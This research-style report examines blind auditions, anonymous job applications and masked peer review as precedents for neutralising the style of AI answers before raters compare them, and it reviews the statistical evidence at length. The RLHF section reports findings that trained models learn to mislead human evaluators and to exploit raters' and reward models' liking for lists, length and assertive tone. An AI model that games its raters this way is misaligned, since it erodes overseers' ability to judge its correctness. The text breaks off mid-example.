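# Blind auditions, anonymous job applications and masked peer review as precedents for removing style from AI answers before people rate them

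## What it means to hide surface cues from an evaluator

Masked evaluation means keeping some information from the people who judge a piece of work, so that it cannot sway them. Orchestras have held auditions behind screens, employers in a French trial read job applications without names, and many academic journals send out manuscripts without the authors' names. Each practice hides a surface cue, which is anything an evaluator can notice other than the quality they should be judging, such as a name, a face, a layout or a tone. Companies that train language models often ask people, known as raters, to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, a task called a preference comparison. A newer proposal, output neutralization, would apply masking to this task. A rewriter (a model or a person) would first put both answers into one plain style, and the rater would see only the rewritten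 versions.

Suppose a user asks whether boiling tap water removes lead. One answer opens with "Absolutely", gives a boiling time in bold and lists the health benefits under a heading. The other says that boiling does not remove lead, and that the lead becomes slightly more concentrated as water evaporates. The second, plainer answer is right, but a rater who knows no chemistry and has two minutes to decide could easily pick the first.

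Raters can miss factual errors in answers that sound assertive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, hid the instruction from crowdworkers, and asked them to mark factual errors. The researchers then checked a subset of answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the researchers found them in 24.6% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore judged the assertive answers to be more accurate when they were less so. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains some of the difference in accuracy, but not why crowdworkers missed it.

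Emphasis alone may sway raters less than this suggests. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that raters in existing preference datasets marked down hedged answers but chose plain answers slightly more often than emphatic ones. Raters may be less likely to mark down a flat "no" about the lead than "no, I think".

### How a comparison trains a model

A swayed choice matters because developers train on it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method of that name (RLHF) in three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions. They collect preference comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, state the usual rule that links scores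 to choices:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

In a sample of 2,500 training examples, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists no doubt deserved to win. But under the formula, a reward model that had learned nothing else from these ratings would give every answer with a list a bonus of about 0.64. The language model can then get that bonus each time it writes a list, so it can develop a habit of using lists even where they don't help.

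Reward models may also favor features that people do not. The same researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery. Across five such features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Training can then raise human approval of a model's answers without a matching rise in correctness, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports. In that study, evaluators' error rate on a question-answering task rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after training. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization skip the separate reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains, but they still learn from the comparisons, so a rater swayed by such features affects them too.

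RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style. If developers use comparisons partly to teach a model to write well, removing style from the answers is a problem, because raters cannot judge writing they never see.

### Source, presentation and facts about the candidate

An organization can hide the source, which is the person or model that produced the work. It can hide the presentation, which covers wording, tone, stated confidence, length, order and formatting. It can also hide facts about the candidate, such as age, address or a criminal record, that may have nothing to do with how the work reads. The practices differ in which of these they hide.

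| Practice | What it hides | What still reaches the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra screen | The source, including the player's looks and movements | The sound of the playing, unaltered |
| Nameless job application | The source, and in some schemes facts such as age or address | Schooling and work history, in the applicant's own words |
| Masked manuscript | The source: authors' names and institutions | The text as the authors wrote it |
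| Neutral rewrite of model answers | The presentation | The claims, in the rewriter's words |

Blind auditions, anonymous job applications and masked peer review mainly hide who produced the work, without changing the work itself. A neutral rewrite changes the answer being judged, and there is little identity to hide because raters usually do not know which model wrote which answer. In the lead example, masking identity would leave the wrong answer as persuasive as before, whereas a rewrite would give the rater two short statements, one saying that boiling removes lead and one saying that it does not, and the rater would have to find out which is true.

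A screen hides the musician without changing the music, but removing style from an AI answer means rewriting it, and the rewriter can drop a qualification or introduce a mistake. Somebody also has to decide what counts as style and what counts as content. The word "probably", for example, affects an answer's tone but is also a claim about how likely the answer is to be true.

The boundary is also slightly unclear in the human cases. For some listeners, a player's bearing on stage is part of the performance, and the screen hides it. A masked manuscript keeps its prose and topic, and a reviewer may work out from these who wrote it. This is called re-identification, and it can undo the masking even when everyone follows the rules.

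### When removing a cue improves judgment

A small model helps show when hiding presentation should be useful. It is an illustration devised for this report, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Take a rater who compares two answers, one right and one wrong. In a share w of judgments, the cue weight, the rater simply picks the better-presented answer. In the rest, the rater ignores presentation and checks the content. Cue validity, h, is how often the better-presented answer is also the correct one. Own-check accuracy, c, is how often the rater's check finds the correct answer. Then:

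accuracy = w·h + (1 − w)·c

Suppose a rater judges a share w of answers by their presentation, with accuracy h, and checks the rest, with accuracy c. If removing presentation makes the rater check every answer, overall accuracy becomes c, a change of w·(c − h). Removal therefore helps only when judging by presentation is less accurate than checking.

Let c = 0.65 be the rater's accuracy from checking alone, h the accuracy of the presentation cue, and w = 0.4 the weight the rater gives that cue. If h = 0.75, the rater's accuracy with presentation in view is 0.69, and removing presentation lowers it by 4 percentage points. If h = 0.45, accuracy is 0.57, and removal raises it by 8 points. The cue weight affects the size of the change but not its direction. A cue that is more accurate than chance can still lower the rater's accuracy. At h = 0.60, accuracy is 0.63, which is 2 points below what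 checking alone would achieve.

That last result depends on the rater using the cue badly. A rater who knew both h and c, and always followed the more reliable guide, would be no less accurate for seeing the presentation. So if the only aim is accuracy, hiding a cue is justified only if evaluators give it too much weight.

How well confidence signals a correct answer varies by model. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models attach expressions of certainty to multiple-choice answers in five languages. Strongly worded answers were wrong about 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These are 2024 models, and the error rates are for single answers, whereas h concerns pairs. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, while the two Llama models were about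 equally accurate whatever their tone. For answers like the Llama models', h would be near 0.5, and removing the cue would gain 6 points with the numbers above. In a separate task with hard trivia questions, people relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time, so they did not discount the wording enough to be safe.

Length can be a much better guide. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess legal documents that a language model had deliberately written at three levels of quality. In paired comparisons, the lawyers preferred the document designed to be better 66.9% of the time. This is close to the 0.65 in the example, but it is overall accuracy, not c, because the lawyers could see each document's length and the better ones tended to be longer. The researchers then ran 300 matched comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer.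 Assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as brevity hurts it, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' edge over chance was associated with length. On that estimate, accuracy without any length advantage would be around 56%. Yang and colleagues decline to call this a bias, since careful legal analysis may take more words. A rewriter that cut both documents to the same length might therefore remove evidence of quality.

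The formula for removal also assumes that a rater who loses one cue starts checking. The rater may instead turn to a residual cue, one that remains after masking or rewriting, such as the order of the answers or a small difference in length. If the rater follows this cue as often as the old one, its validity, h′, replaces h in the formula. Starting from the bad case of h = 0.45, a residual cue that is right half the time brings accuracy to 0.59, a gain of 2 points instead of 8. With h′ = 0.40, accuracy falls to 0.55, which is lower than before the rewriting.

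Rewriting can also change c, because it may alter the work the evaluator checks, which identity masking leaves intact. If a clumsy rewrite lowered c from 0.65 to 0.60, the 8-point gain would drop to 3, even for a rater who checked every time.

For some prompts, it is doubtful whether c means anything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct a preference on the spot from contextual cues, particularly on questions of value, and that training then treats these preferences as signal. When they filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater has no settled view, removing a cue may leave only noise in the rating.

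### Dislike and statistical discrimination

The effect of hiding a name or a face depends on why evaluators were responding to it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) sets out the two traditional explanations. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker proposed in 1957, an employer dislikes hiring members of a group even though they are equally productive. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, the employer cares only about productivity but cannot observe it well, so they judge an individual partly by what they believe about the average productivity of that person's group.

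Phelps's version has a simple form:

estimate = k·(individual's signal) + (1 − k)·(group average)

The weight k is the variance of productivity within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the signal. Suppose two applicants both score 70 on a test, and the employer believes that one group averages 60 and the other 50. If the two variances are equal, k is 0.5, and the employer estimates 65 for one applicant and 60 for the other. With a better test that raises k to 0.8, the estimates are 68 and 66. The gap narrows even though the employer's beliefs about the groups have not changed.

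The two accounts predict different results from masking. If dislike causes the gap, hiding the name helps the disfavoured group and can also improve selection, because the evaluator stops passing over good candidates. If accurate beliefs cause it, hiding the name can still narrow the gap, but the evaluator loses useful information and selection may get worse. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, also considers evaluators whose beliefs about a group are wrong. Hiding the name can improve their choices because it removes information they misread. Economists have mostly neglected this possibility. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2021) reports that under 7% of empirical papers consider it.

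One way to tell the explanations apart is to hide the names and compare how the chosen candidates turn out. Uchida did this with 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference. The papers that masked reviewers would have accepted were about as good, judged by citations and publication up to five years later, as those that unmasked reviewers would have accepted. That result is hard to explain by accurate statistical discrimination alone. Kabir and Ruan (2023), in *Racial Disparities*, reach a similar conclusion about online lending. With names on the application, ethnic minority applicants were 10.6% less likely to receive an offer than otherwise identical majority applicants, and anonymity removed the gap. If lenders had been inferring real risk from the names, minority borrowers should have repaid less well once the names were hidden. Kabir and Ruan found no significant difference in loan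 performance before or after.

Masking can also change how candidates behave, which the w, h, c model leaves out. Taylor and Yildirim's *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (2011) analyses an evaluator who can choose whether to see a candidate's ability before judging a project. An evaluator who sees it ends up too strict with weak candidates and too lenient with strong ones. Blind review ignores valuable information but often gives better incentives, and it becomes more attractive when the evaluator has a precise signal of the project's quality, which resembles a high c. Droege's *First impression biases in the performing arts* uses a related model of auditions to show that a sufficiently biased evaluator gains by committing to a blind audition, because high-ability applicants then have a stronger reason to put in effort.

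The distinction between taste and inference applies to presentation too. A rater may choose the confident answer because confident answers have usually turned out to be right, which is how Phelps's employer reasons, or simply because they enjoy reading it. Nobody is obliged to accommodate an employer's distaste for a group, but developers might want the model to learn a reader's liking for clear and assured prose.

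## The orchestra screen and the dispute over what it achieved

American orchestras adopted the audition screen largely to curb favoritism. Until around 1970, the music director of a leading orchestra handpicked most of its players, usually from the male students of a few teachers. Orchestras then began to advertise vacancies widely and gave committees of players a say in hiring, but a committee could still recognize a favorite by sight. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, describe the screen as a way to limit the director's power, but add that nobody knows why the Boston Symphony Orchestra adopted one as early as 1952.

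Over the same years the orchestras hired many more women. Women made up under 10% of new players before 1970, but from the early 1980s they were about 35% in Boston and Chicago and about half in New York. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse tried to measure how much of that rise the screen had caused. Politicians and TED speakers have often cited the paper as proof that masking works.

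### What the jury hears

The screen is either a heavy cloth that lets sound through or something like a large room divider. The orchestra's personnel manager gives each candidate a number, and only the manager can match numbers to names. Some orchestras roll out a carpet to the middle of the stage to muffle footsteps that could reveal a candidate's sex. Otherwise, the manager may ask a woman to take off her shoes and then supply the footsteps himself. Jurors write their ratings next to the number and learn no names until the last screened round is over. A speaker quoted in La Scena Musicale's *Blind auditions and nurturing diversity* says that juries have up to 15 people and that candidates may not speak, but can send the jury questions through a neutral go-between.

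Most auditions have a preliminary round, a semifinal and a final, although many orchestras had no semifinal until the 1980s. The committee can advance as many people as it likes from the early rounds, but the final usually produces one hire. Fang and O'Flaherty describe a 2014 audition at the Metropolitan Opera that drew 208 résumés for one job.

The screen covers only part of this process. In the records Goldin and Rouse collected, 84% of preliminary rounds used a screen, but only 17% of finals did, and the music director almost always attends the final. Many orchestras also reject some applicants based on their résumés before anyone plays, and put the winner through a trial period in rehearsals and concerts, with no masking at either stage.

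The screen hides the player's movements, which can affect how people judge music, but it doesn't change the sound, so a juror who knows the field might still recognize a player by ear. Goldin and Rouse argue that this rarely happens, because the jury hears so little. Candidates play short excerpts chosen by the orchestra, which leave little room for personal style, and they typically get 5 to 10 minutes, particularly in the early rounds, so jurors have little time to notice it. A journal referee, by contrast, reads a whole paper, with its methods and citations. Orchestras also generally have no standing jury that would get to know the regular candidates. The musicians and personnel managers Goldin and Rouse consulted all denied that jurors could identify the vast majority of players, and said that jurors who guessed were wrong more often than not. The whole committee votes, so one juror's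 correct guess might not change the result.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on testimony from people inside the system. Goldin and Rouse had no record of jurors' guesses to check against the names. The testimony is also about identifying particular players, whereas a juror who prefers men only has to guess the candidate's sex. The paper gives no figures on how often jurors could do that from the sound.

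### Comparing musicians with themselves

Goldin and Rouse obtained eight major orchestras' audition records from the late 1950s to 1995. They worked out each musician's sex mainly from first names. Their sample has 7,065 people in 588 rounds. Many played in more than one round, so it contains 14,121 person-rounds, each of which is one person's appearance in one round.

In the raw records, women did worse relative to men when there was a screen. In preliminary rounds not followed by a semifinal, the percentage of women who advanced was 4.8 points lower than the percentage of men with a screen and 1.2 points higher without one. Women also did worse relative to men with a screen in every other type of round.

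Goldin and Rouse suggest that the screen changed who auditioned. If women expected a fairer hearing, more of them may have auditioned, including weaker players, and the average woman behind a screen would then have been weaker than the average woman without one. This could produce the raw pattern even if the screen helped every woman. Goldin and Rouse concede in a footnote that they could not show empirically that the pool had changed in this way.

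They therefore compared musicians with themselves. Suppose a violinist advances from one of four unscreened preliminaries and from two of four screened ones. Her underlying talent is the same in both sets, so it cannot explain the difference. Screened rounds might be easier for everyone, however, so the method also takes the average change among men who played both ways and subtracts it from the average change among women. Economists call this an individual fixed-effects design, and it makes three assumptions:

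- **Women did not improve faster than men between their unscreened and screened auditions.** Screened auditions tended to come later, so faster improvement would look like an effect of the screen. Goldin and Rouse adjusted for the number of earlier auditions and the years since the last one, which changed little.
- **Orchestras with screens were not friendlier to women for other reasons.** The authors found that orchestras with more women were not significantly more likely to adopt a screen. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out other differences in attitude.
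- **Musicians who auditioned repeatedly resemble the rest.** A player who wins a job at the first attempt may never audition again, and a discouraged one may give up. Only 6% of the musicians played the same type of round both with and without a screen, and the estimates depend on them.

The clearest example comes from the preliminary rounds without semifinals. Among musicians whom juries heard both with and without a screen, women advanced 28.6% of the time with it (32 of 112 attempts) and 19.3% without it (18 of 93). Men advanced 20.2% of the time with it and 22.5% without it. The women's rate was 9.3 percentage points higher with the screen and the men's was 2.3 points lower, a relative gain of 11.6 points for women.

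To judge how much of this could be luck, we need its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. Each of the four rates has its own. If the rates are independent, the standard error of the relative gain is:

√(4.3² + 4.1² + 2.6² + 3.1²) ≈ 7.2 points

The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly −3 to +26 points. About ten more women advanced behind the screen than the unscreened rate would predict. The rates are not fully independent, since the same people contribute to more than one of them. According to a note under the figures, the unscreened preliminaries came from a single orchestra, so some other practice at that orchestra could account for part of the gap, a possibility the standard error does not reflect.

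Goldin and Rouse then ran regressions that also adjust for factors such as the year, the instrument and the number of candidates. The table gives the effect of the screen on women's chances of advancing, relative to men's.

| Type of round | Effect on women relative to men (points) | Standard error | Person-rounds from musicians heard both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | +11.1 | 6.7 | 639 |
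| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | −2.5 | 25.1 | 55 |
| Semifinal | −23.5 | 13.3 | 223 |
| Final | +33.1 | 18.1 | 67 |
| All rounds, three orchestras that changed policy | +4.1 | 3.9 | 1,776 |

Every estimate in the table is less than two standard errors from zero. The paper calls the effects in the first type of preliminary round and in the final round statistically significant, but they are significant only at the looser 10% threshold.

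The result for finals is especially fragile. Among musicians heard both with and without a screen, women won 4 of 17 screened attempts and 2 of 23 unscreened ones, while men won none of 12 screened attempts and 2 of 15 unscreened ones. In these raw figures, women gained 28 percentage points relative to men with the screen. If one of those 12 men had won, that gain would have been 20 points.

The semifinals pose another problem for the paper's argument, because the screen seems to have hurt women there, and the authors found the same result across periods, instruments and orchestras. They suggest that juries may have favored women in unscreened semifinals to get more of them into the final, which a jury can do only if it can see who is playing. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result and have no separate evidence for it. If it is right, knowing a player's sex led juries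 to favor women in some cases and disfavor them in others, and the effect of hiding it would depend on what the jury wanted at that stage.

The last row of the table best addresses the worry about friendlier orchestras, because it compares musicians who auditioned for the same orchestra before and after it changed its policy. It is also the smallest of the positive estimates, with a 95% range from about −4 to +12 points. The data are compatible with no effect or with a very large one, given that about 18% of candidates advance in a typical preliminary round.

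### From advancing to being hired

Women could advance more often without being hired more often, so Goldin and Rouse also estimated the effect on hiring, comparing auditions that used a screen in every round with all the others. Women's chance of being hired, relative to men's, was 1.1 percentage points higher in the fully screened auditions, with a standard error of 1.3. After further adjustments, the difference was 0.6 points, with the same standard error.

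One percentage point is a large change when fewer than 3% of candidates win. The paper illustrates this with assumed numbers based on its records. In an audition with 30 candidates for one job, each woman's chance is about 1.7% if 6 candidates are women and women win 10% of such jobs. Her chance is about 3.9% if 9 are women and women win 35%. This rise of 2.2 points accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in women's share of new hires, and the larger number of female candidates accounts for the rest. The screen's estimated effect is about 1 point, roughly half of the rise, so the paper attributes about a third of the growth to the screen.

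The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from an estimate smaller than its own standard error. A third is therefore a reasonable reading of the central figure, although the true share could be much larger or smaller.

Goldin and Rouse made a second estimate from the membership lists of 11 orchestras, which show 1,128 new players between 1970 and 1996. By this estimate, the screen raised the chance that a new player was a woman by 7.5 percentage points, which would be 30% of the total increase in women's share of new hires. This estimate is also imprecise, at about 1.3 standard errors from zero. In their 1997 working paper, Goldin and Rouse credited the screen with 30% to 55% of the increase, but they kept only the 30% figure in the published article.

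The membership lists also help narrow down why juries might have preferred men. Orchestras may have practiced statistical discrimination, for example by expecting women to leave sooner or take more time off. Goldin and Rouse found that women took 0.067 leaves a year and men 0.061, a statistically insignificant difference, and that both stayed about equally long. Accurate beliefs about turnover and leave therefore cannot explain a preference for men. Mistaken beliefs or dislike of women could, and Goldin and Rouse report that several renowned conductors had said women played less well.

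### The 50 percent claim

The paper became famous for a sentence in its last paragraphs, which states that the screen increases "by 50 percent" the probability that a woman will advance from "certain preliminary rounds", and increases her chance of winning the final severalfold. The paper doesn't show how the first figure was calculated. It most likely comes from the two rates for women in preliminaries without semifinals, since 28.6 divided by 19.3 is 1.48. If so, the 50 percent is the 9.3-point gain from the worked example, expressed as a relative increase. The gain's standard error is about 5.9 points, so the 95% range again includes zero.

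People who repeated the claim often left out that it applied only to certain preliminary rounds. Even a skeptical article in Hot Air (2019) describes it as a claim that women's chances of being hired rose by 50%. Among musicians who auditioned both with and without full screening, the raw hiring rate for women rose by a similar proportion, from 1.7% to 2.7%, but that comparison is based on only about ten hires without full screening and twelve with it.

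The doubts reached a wide audience in 2019, though the blog Graph Paper Diaries had pointed out the mixed results two years earlier, according to its post *From the Archives* (2019). Jonatan Pallesen, a Danish data scientist, made the most detailed case in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*. He observed that in the raw figures men do better in screened rounds, that the samples of musicians heard both ways are too small to support a conclusion, and that the results swing from round to round. Only one p-value in the main regressions, 0.042, is below the usual 0.05 threshold. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) Pallesen noted that the study included at least eight such tests, and that a standard correction for multiple tests raises the p-value to about 0.33.

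That correction is fair, but the p-value is for a slightly different comparison from the one in dispute. It comes from testing whether women did better in screened finals than in unscreened ones, without subtracting the change for men. The relative effect in finals, +33.1 with a standard error of 18.1, misses the significance threshold even before any correction. Pallesen has less support for reading the raw figures as a slight sign that the screen helped men. He acknowledges that weaker female applicants could explain those figures and that the male advantage disappears with controls.

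Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, read the paper after seeing Pallesen's post and could not work out where the 50% came from. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* quotes his objection to making a big deal of point estimates "when the standard errors are so large". He did not blame the authors much, since few researchers in 2000 took such problems seriously enough. He was more critical of their remark that almost all the estimates were "economically significant", meaning large enough to matter. Small, noisy samples tend to produce large estimates, so the size of an estimate is poor evidence that the effect is real.

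In October 2019 Christina Hoff Sommers of the American Enterprise Institute repeated these criticisms in *The Wall Street Journal*. She also cited an Australian trial in which hiding applicants' sex on written applications made managers less likely to shortlist women. The trial shows that masking can work against women where evaluators already favor them, but it doesn't show how American orchestra juries treated women in the 1970s, because the evaluators, the job and the material they judged were all different.

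Goldin and Rouse had conceded much of this in the original article. They warned in the abstract that some estimates have large standard errors and that one persistent effect goes in the opposite direction. They admitted in the conclusion that some of the main estimates fail standard tests of significance and that they depend on a much smaller group than the full sample. They asked readers to go by the weight of the evidence instead. But they also put the 50% figure in the conclusion without its standard error, and that was the figure other people repeated.

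Goldin replied in an interview for Faye Flam's column in The Japan Times, *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019). She explained that the figure comes from isolating the people who auditioned both with and without a screen, and that it applies only to certain stages, as the paper had said. Her explanation supports the reading of 28.6 against 19.3 but doesn't answer the complaint about noise. Flam makes the better defense when she argues that data too noisy to establish an effect do not show that there was none.

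The critics are right that the study does not establish that the screen helped women, let alone by 50%. It is still some evidence that it did, since the estimates that control for ability are mostly positive. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by redoing the calculations because the audition records are confidential.

### Asian musicians

Fang and O'Flaherty used the public membership lists to test whether the screen also helped Asian musicians. They contacted orchestra archives and worked out the identities of eight of the eleven anonymous orchestras. They identified Asian players by surname and compared hiring before and after each orchestra first used a screen, allowing for the general trend over time and for lasting differences between orchestras.

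Orchestras hired an estimated four times as many Asian musicians with a screen as without one. The share of Asian members rose by 0.57 percentage points, or about half a player in an orchestra of 100, with a standard error of 0.14 points. This is much stronger statistical evidence than any of the results for women.

They are also harder to interpret. The number of Asian musicians an orchestra hires depends on how many audition and how well each one does, and Fang and O'Flaherty had no data on who auditioned. They argue that a larger pool of applicants would also be a benefit of the screen, because musicians who expect discrimination may not pay to travel to an audition. That is reasonable if the screen itself drew them in. But if an orchestra became more open in other ways at the same time, the estimated effect of the screen would include the effects of those changes. The standard error for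 the share of members may also be too small. Players stay for decades, so an orchestra's share in one year is mostly its share from the year before, and 463 yearly observations of eight orchestras contain much less information than 463 independent observations would.

The percentage of Black, Indigenous and other musicians of color, however, has not risen significantly over the years, according to the League of American Orchestras' introduction to its panel discussion *Rethinking Blind Auditions*. A screen affects only the people who audition, so it cannot make up for unequal access to lessons, instruments or conservatories.

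### New auditions in France

The best new evidence comes from France. In *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (2024), Parodi, Périvier and colleagues used records of 322 competitions at 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021, with 5,298 musicians, to study whether the screen's effect depends on the instrument. Women are common among French flutists and violinists and rare among trombonists and tuba players, and jurors know this.

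The researchers left out first rounds, where the standard varies widely and juries quickly eliminate many candidates. They also left out any round whose candidates had come through an unscreened round, because bias there could already have shaped the group. They then picked one performance at random for each musician, which left 1,339 performances. As a result, their study compares different people with and without a screen, unlike the American study. They assume that musicians don't choose competitions based on whether there is a screen, since permanent jobs are too rare for anyone to be picky.

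Musicians did better on instruments that their own sex seldom plays when they auditioned behind a screen, and the pattern reversed without one. For an instrument on which 10% of players are women, a woman's odds of passing a round (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) were, in the model, about 1.5 times a man's with a screen and about half a man's without one. For an instrument on which 75% are women, her odds were about half a man's with a screen and about twice his without one. The screen made little difference to either sex where the numbers of men and women were roughly balanced.

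The reversal is fairly secure statistically, with the key coefficient about 2.6 standard errors from zero. The evidence for the pattern in screened auditions is weaker. Parodi and colleagues attribute that pattern to a survivor effect. They argue that a girl who takes up the trombone meets more discouragement than a boy does, so the women who reach an audition tend to be unusually good. In their account, a jury that can see the players favors those who look typical for the instrument, and this more than cancels the women's advantage.

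On this account, the screen should help female trombonists and male flutists, so whether it helps women depends on the instrument. Its average effect across all instruments could therefore be small even if juries were strongly biased on many of them. This might also help explain why the American estimates are so unsteady, but women were rare in most sections of American orchestras when the screens went up, so if the French pattern held there, the screens should have helped women. Goldin and Rouse adjusted for instrument but did not report how the screen's effect on advancing varied with the share of each instrument's players who were women.

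Parodi and colleagues treat the verdict on a screened audition as a measure of how well someone plays, so they count any departure from it as bias. None of these studies followed the successful candidates to see who did better in the job, the way Uchida followed conference papers. The claim that a screen picks better musicians therefore depends on assuming that an orchestra needs to know only how a candidate sounds over a few minutes of set excerpts. Orchestras want to know more, which is why many watch the winner at work during a trial period before confirming the job.

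## Anonymous job applications and what employers infer without the name

A job application without a name still describes a whole career, whereas a screened audition gives the jury little except a few minutes of playing. Residual cues such as two years without work, a school in a poor part of town or an awkward sentence in the cover letter may suggest to employers the background that the name would have revealed.

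Schemes differ in how much they hide. *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2011) evaluates a French trial in which the public employment service deleted the personal details at the top of the résumé, such as name, address and date of birth, and left the rest unchanged. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) describes a stricter scheme run by the city of Helsinki. Managers there received a summary file that left out the applicant's name, address, age, language skills and place of study, and showed how long the applicant had worked but not when. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) describes a scheme in Gothenburg, where applicants entered their education and experience on a separate form and personnel staff checked it for anything that could identify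 the applicant.

The French scheme hid almost nothing except applicants' identities. The two Nordic schemes also put every applicant's history into the same layout, which removed some of the presentation too. But applicants kept some of their own wording, and managers in Helsinki still read the motivation letters.

The language of those letters can affect who gets an interview. *Language Proficiency and Hiring of Immigrants* describes a field experiment in which researchers sent employers thousands of fictitious applications. A linguist helped them add typical second-language features to the cover letters. Applicants who wrote like native speakers received almost twice as many callbacks (invitations to an interview) as those with the weakest language. Hiding the name leaves this cue in place, at least when applicants write their letters without AI. Employers can fairly use it for a job that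 involves writing, but much less so for other jobs.

### The French trial

France passed a law in 2006 that required companies with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the decree needed to put it into force. In November 2009 the employment service, Pôle emploi, began a one-year trial in eight départements instead. It invited employers of that size who were filling a job of more than three months and wanted help with preselection. An adviser first chose suitable candidates, and then a random draw decided whether the employer would get their résumés with or without the personal details. When the résumés were anonymous, the adviser also arranged the interviews, so the employer didn't learn who the candidates were until they met.

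J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports in its summary, *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, that 1,005 firms took part, 62% of those invited. The main results cover 598 jobs and 1,268 candidates. Employers could still receive ordinary résumés through other channels, which produced about two-thirds of the hires.

The researchers defined minority candidates as immigrants, children of immigrant fathers, and residents of deprived neighborhoods that the state had marked out for support. About half of the candidates belonged to this group. The table gives the results from the 2011 evaluation.

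| Outcome | Named résumé | Anonymous résumé | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates interviewed | 9.5% | 4.6% | −4.9 |
| Other candidates interviewed | 11.9% | 17.8% | +5.9 |
| Minority candidates hired | 2.1% | 1.7% | −0.4 |
| Other candidates hired | 2.2% | 5.2% | +3.0 |

Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview when applications showed names, and 13.2 points less likely when they didn't. The gap widened by almost 11 points, and the 95% range excludes zero. The gap in hiring widened by about 3.5 points, but with a 95% range from 7.6 points wider to 0.7 points narrower. J-PAL gives nearly the same figures from the later published analysis, 10.7 and 3.7 points.

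Minority candidates were at a disadvantage when employers sorted the résumés, but apparently not when employers met them. Assuming every hire followed an interview, employers in the anonymous group hired about 37% of the minority candidates they interviewed and 29% of the others. These percentages are rough because the trial led to few hires.

The interview effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Behaghel and colleagues checked whether anonymity made a difference for each of four traits (sex, age, origin and neighborhood), then built the minority group from the two for which it did. Choosing a group this way tends to exaggerate the effect. The estimate also shrank in some alternative analyses, for example when the researchers added candidates whom advisers had put forward after the draw, and it was not always statistically significant. But it never changed sign, and nothing in the trial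 suggests that anonymity helped minority candidates. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that the government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results.

### Why minority candidates lost interviews

Employers who knew that researchers were watching might have treated named minority candidates unusually well, which would have made anonymity look worse. The researchers therefore followed 146 establishments from the named group after the trial ended. Minority candidates at these establishments were 1.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview during the trial and 2.1 points more likely afterwards. The change was not statistically significant, and minority candidates would have done worse after the trial, not better, if observation had been helping them.

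The researchers took two other explanations more seriously. One is that the firms that volunteered already favored minority candidates, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. These firms do seem to have been unusual. Minority candidates were about as likely as anyone else to get an interview at participating firms that received named résumés, but less likely at firms outside the trial. J-PAL describes the participating firms as twice as likely to interview minority candidates. The harm from anonymity was especially large, at 32 points, among recruiters who named at least one friend with a Muslim or African first name, but there were only 65 of them, and the difference from other recruiters could be due to chance.

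Favoritism among volunteers can't fully explain the result, though. Firms that deliberately favor minority candidates would probably report some action against discrimination if asked in a survey. Yet anonymity reduced minority candidates' relative chances by 20.7 points at firms that reported none, compared with 10.2 points at firms that reported some. The difference is not statistically significant, but if favoritism were the main cause, the reduction should have been larger at the firms that reported some action.

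The remaining explanation is that anonymity removed information that helps employers interpret the rest of the résumé. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Resumes* (2015), the published version of the study, offers this explanation alongside the selection of firms. An employer may forgive a long spell without work if the address suggests that the candidate has had trouble getting hired, or a spelling mistake if the name suggests that French is not the candidate's first language. An anonymous résumé still shows the gap and the mistake, but not the address or name that might have excused them.

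An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority candidates apply, and half of each group could do the job well. Few capable majority candidates have a long gap in their work history, but many capable minority candidates do because other employers have turned them down. The employer knows all this and interviews anyone with at least a 40% chance of being capable.

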